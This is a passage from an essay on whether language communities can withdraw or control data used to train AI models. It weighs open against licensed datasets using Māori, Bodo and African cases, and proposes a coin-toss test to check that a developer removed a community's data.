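Judgements are still easier to withdraw than training text, because preference training comes late. Okapi's 42,000 comparisons for one language, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, come to 42 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, about 360,000 times as many. A developer that keeps a copy of the model from before preference training, and records which judge made each choice, can drop a judge and repeat the preference training and any later stages with a small fraction of the original computing. A consent form could promise that a withdrawal will take effect in the next version, which no developer could sensibly promise for a story in the original training text.

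A developer could also store everything learned from one community's data in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared model. Deleting the adapter restores the shared model exactly. The community could keep the adapter on its own server, which would be possession in OCAP's sense. This protection fails if the developer has meanwhile trained other models on the adapted model's answers, a practice that Te Hiku's terms for Kaituhi are meant to prevent.

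Withdrawal also may not have the effect the community wants. If every Bodo judge withdrew, the model would still answer in Bodo, but it would go back to extrapolating from other people's preferences.

### The case for leaving data open

Similarly, when a community never shares its data, the result is often a bad model rather than no model, because companies still have whatever they scraped. The grandmother who speaks only Bodo then gets worse advice than she might have had. The blog commentary on data collectives warns that restrictions could also push a language out of the models everyone uses and make it irrelevant. A Taipei Times columnist goes further and writes that a language's disappearance from machines hastens its decline. That is plausible, but the column offers no evidence.

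Open resources also help small groups. Te Hiku built its recogniser first with Mozilla's DeepSpeech and later with Nvidia software, both open for others to use. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a Māori voice that researchers Keegan and Eng made with Piper, another open system. They needed less than eight hours of good recordings, where the usual advice is hundreds, and the voice had an error rate of 6.78%. It runs offline on an ordinary computer, so no company has to be involved. A strong majority of the activists and teachers whom Mager and colleagues questioned said their communities put no restrictions on sharing the language.

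Omino replies that African communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company get the same dataset on the same terms, but only the company has the computers and staff to turn it into a product quickly, and its product may take the market before a local one exists. This argument applies well to Dholuo but less well to Kunwinjku, since hardly anyone expects to make money from a chatbot with 2,000 possible users. A company that had to pay for Kunwinjku data would probably leave it out.

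The same disagreement appears in the new coalition's founding document, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which commits members to consent and local ownership, but also to making non-proprietary data "open to every builder". Members can keep both commitments if a community agrees to complete openness. If it agrees to share its data with a local university but not with Google, they will have to choose between the commitments, or class the data as proprietary and leave it out.

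A community that owns its data can still choose to share it. When Google improved the pronunciation of Māori place names in its maps, the guardian of the word list was Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). Te Hiku still got its recordings when the public broadcaster set conditions, and Meta still came to negotiate when the Pakistani communities did the same. In each case, the people setting terms had something the other side wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. A settlement of 50 people has the same right to set terms but far less to bargain with, so it may gain nothing beyond the ability to refuse.

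Small communities might do best by using openly shared tools while keeping their recordings closed. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year, government-funded project, is based on this idea. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the project's aim as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own speech tools while keeping sovereignty over their data. This approach answers much of the argument from small groups' needs, because they mostly need other people's software and already have their own recordings. It doesn't help people who rely on a large company's general chatbot.

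### Tossing a coin to check

A community could test for itself whether a developer had removed the community's judgements. It would hide 400 pairs of equally good answers among its real preference data and toss a coin to decide which answer in each pair to mark as better. A model that has never trained on these pairs should match about 200 of the marks by chance, give or take 10 (one standard deviation).

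After training, the model's agreement with the community's judgements should be higher. The community would then withdraw all its data and test the next version. A result near 200, the level expected by chance, would fit with proper removal, while 230 or more, three standard deviations above chance, would be strong evidence that the judgements still influenced the model. The developer would have to let the community see how probable the model finds each answer, and must not know which pairs are used in the test. If agreement never rose after training, the test couldn't detect removal, but individual judgements would also seem to leave so little trace that withdrawing one hardly matters.

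Settling the dispute over openness would take a slower experiment. The Gates coalition could look for several dozen languages whose communities would accept having their data released either openly or on terms like NOODL's, then choose between the two at random for each dataset. After five years, researchers would compare how well large models served speakers of each language, how many tools local people had built, what the communities had received, and what happened when someone broke the terms.

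If languages with openly released data had much better models than languages with licensed data, and just as many local tools, control would have left speakers of the second group much worse off. If the languages with licensed data did about as well and their communities had also received money or training, there would be little reason to insist on full openness. If companies ignored the license terms and nobody could stop them, a community would really control only the recordings it had never shared.
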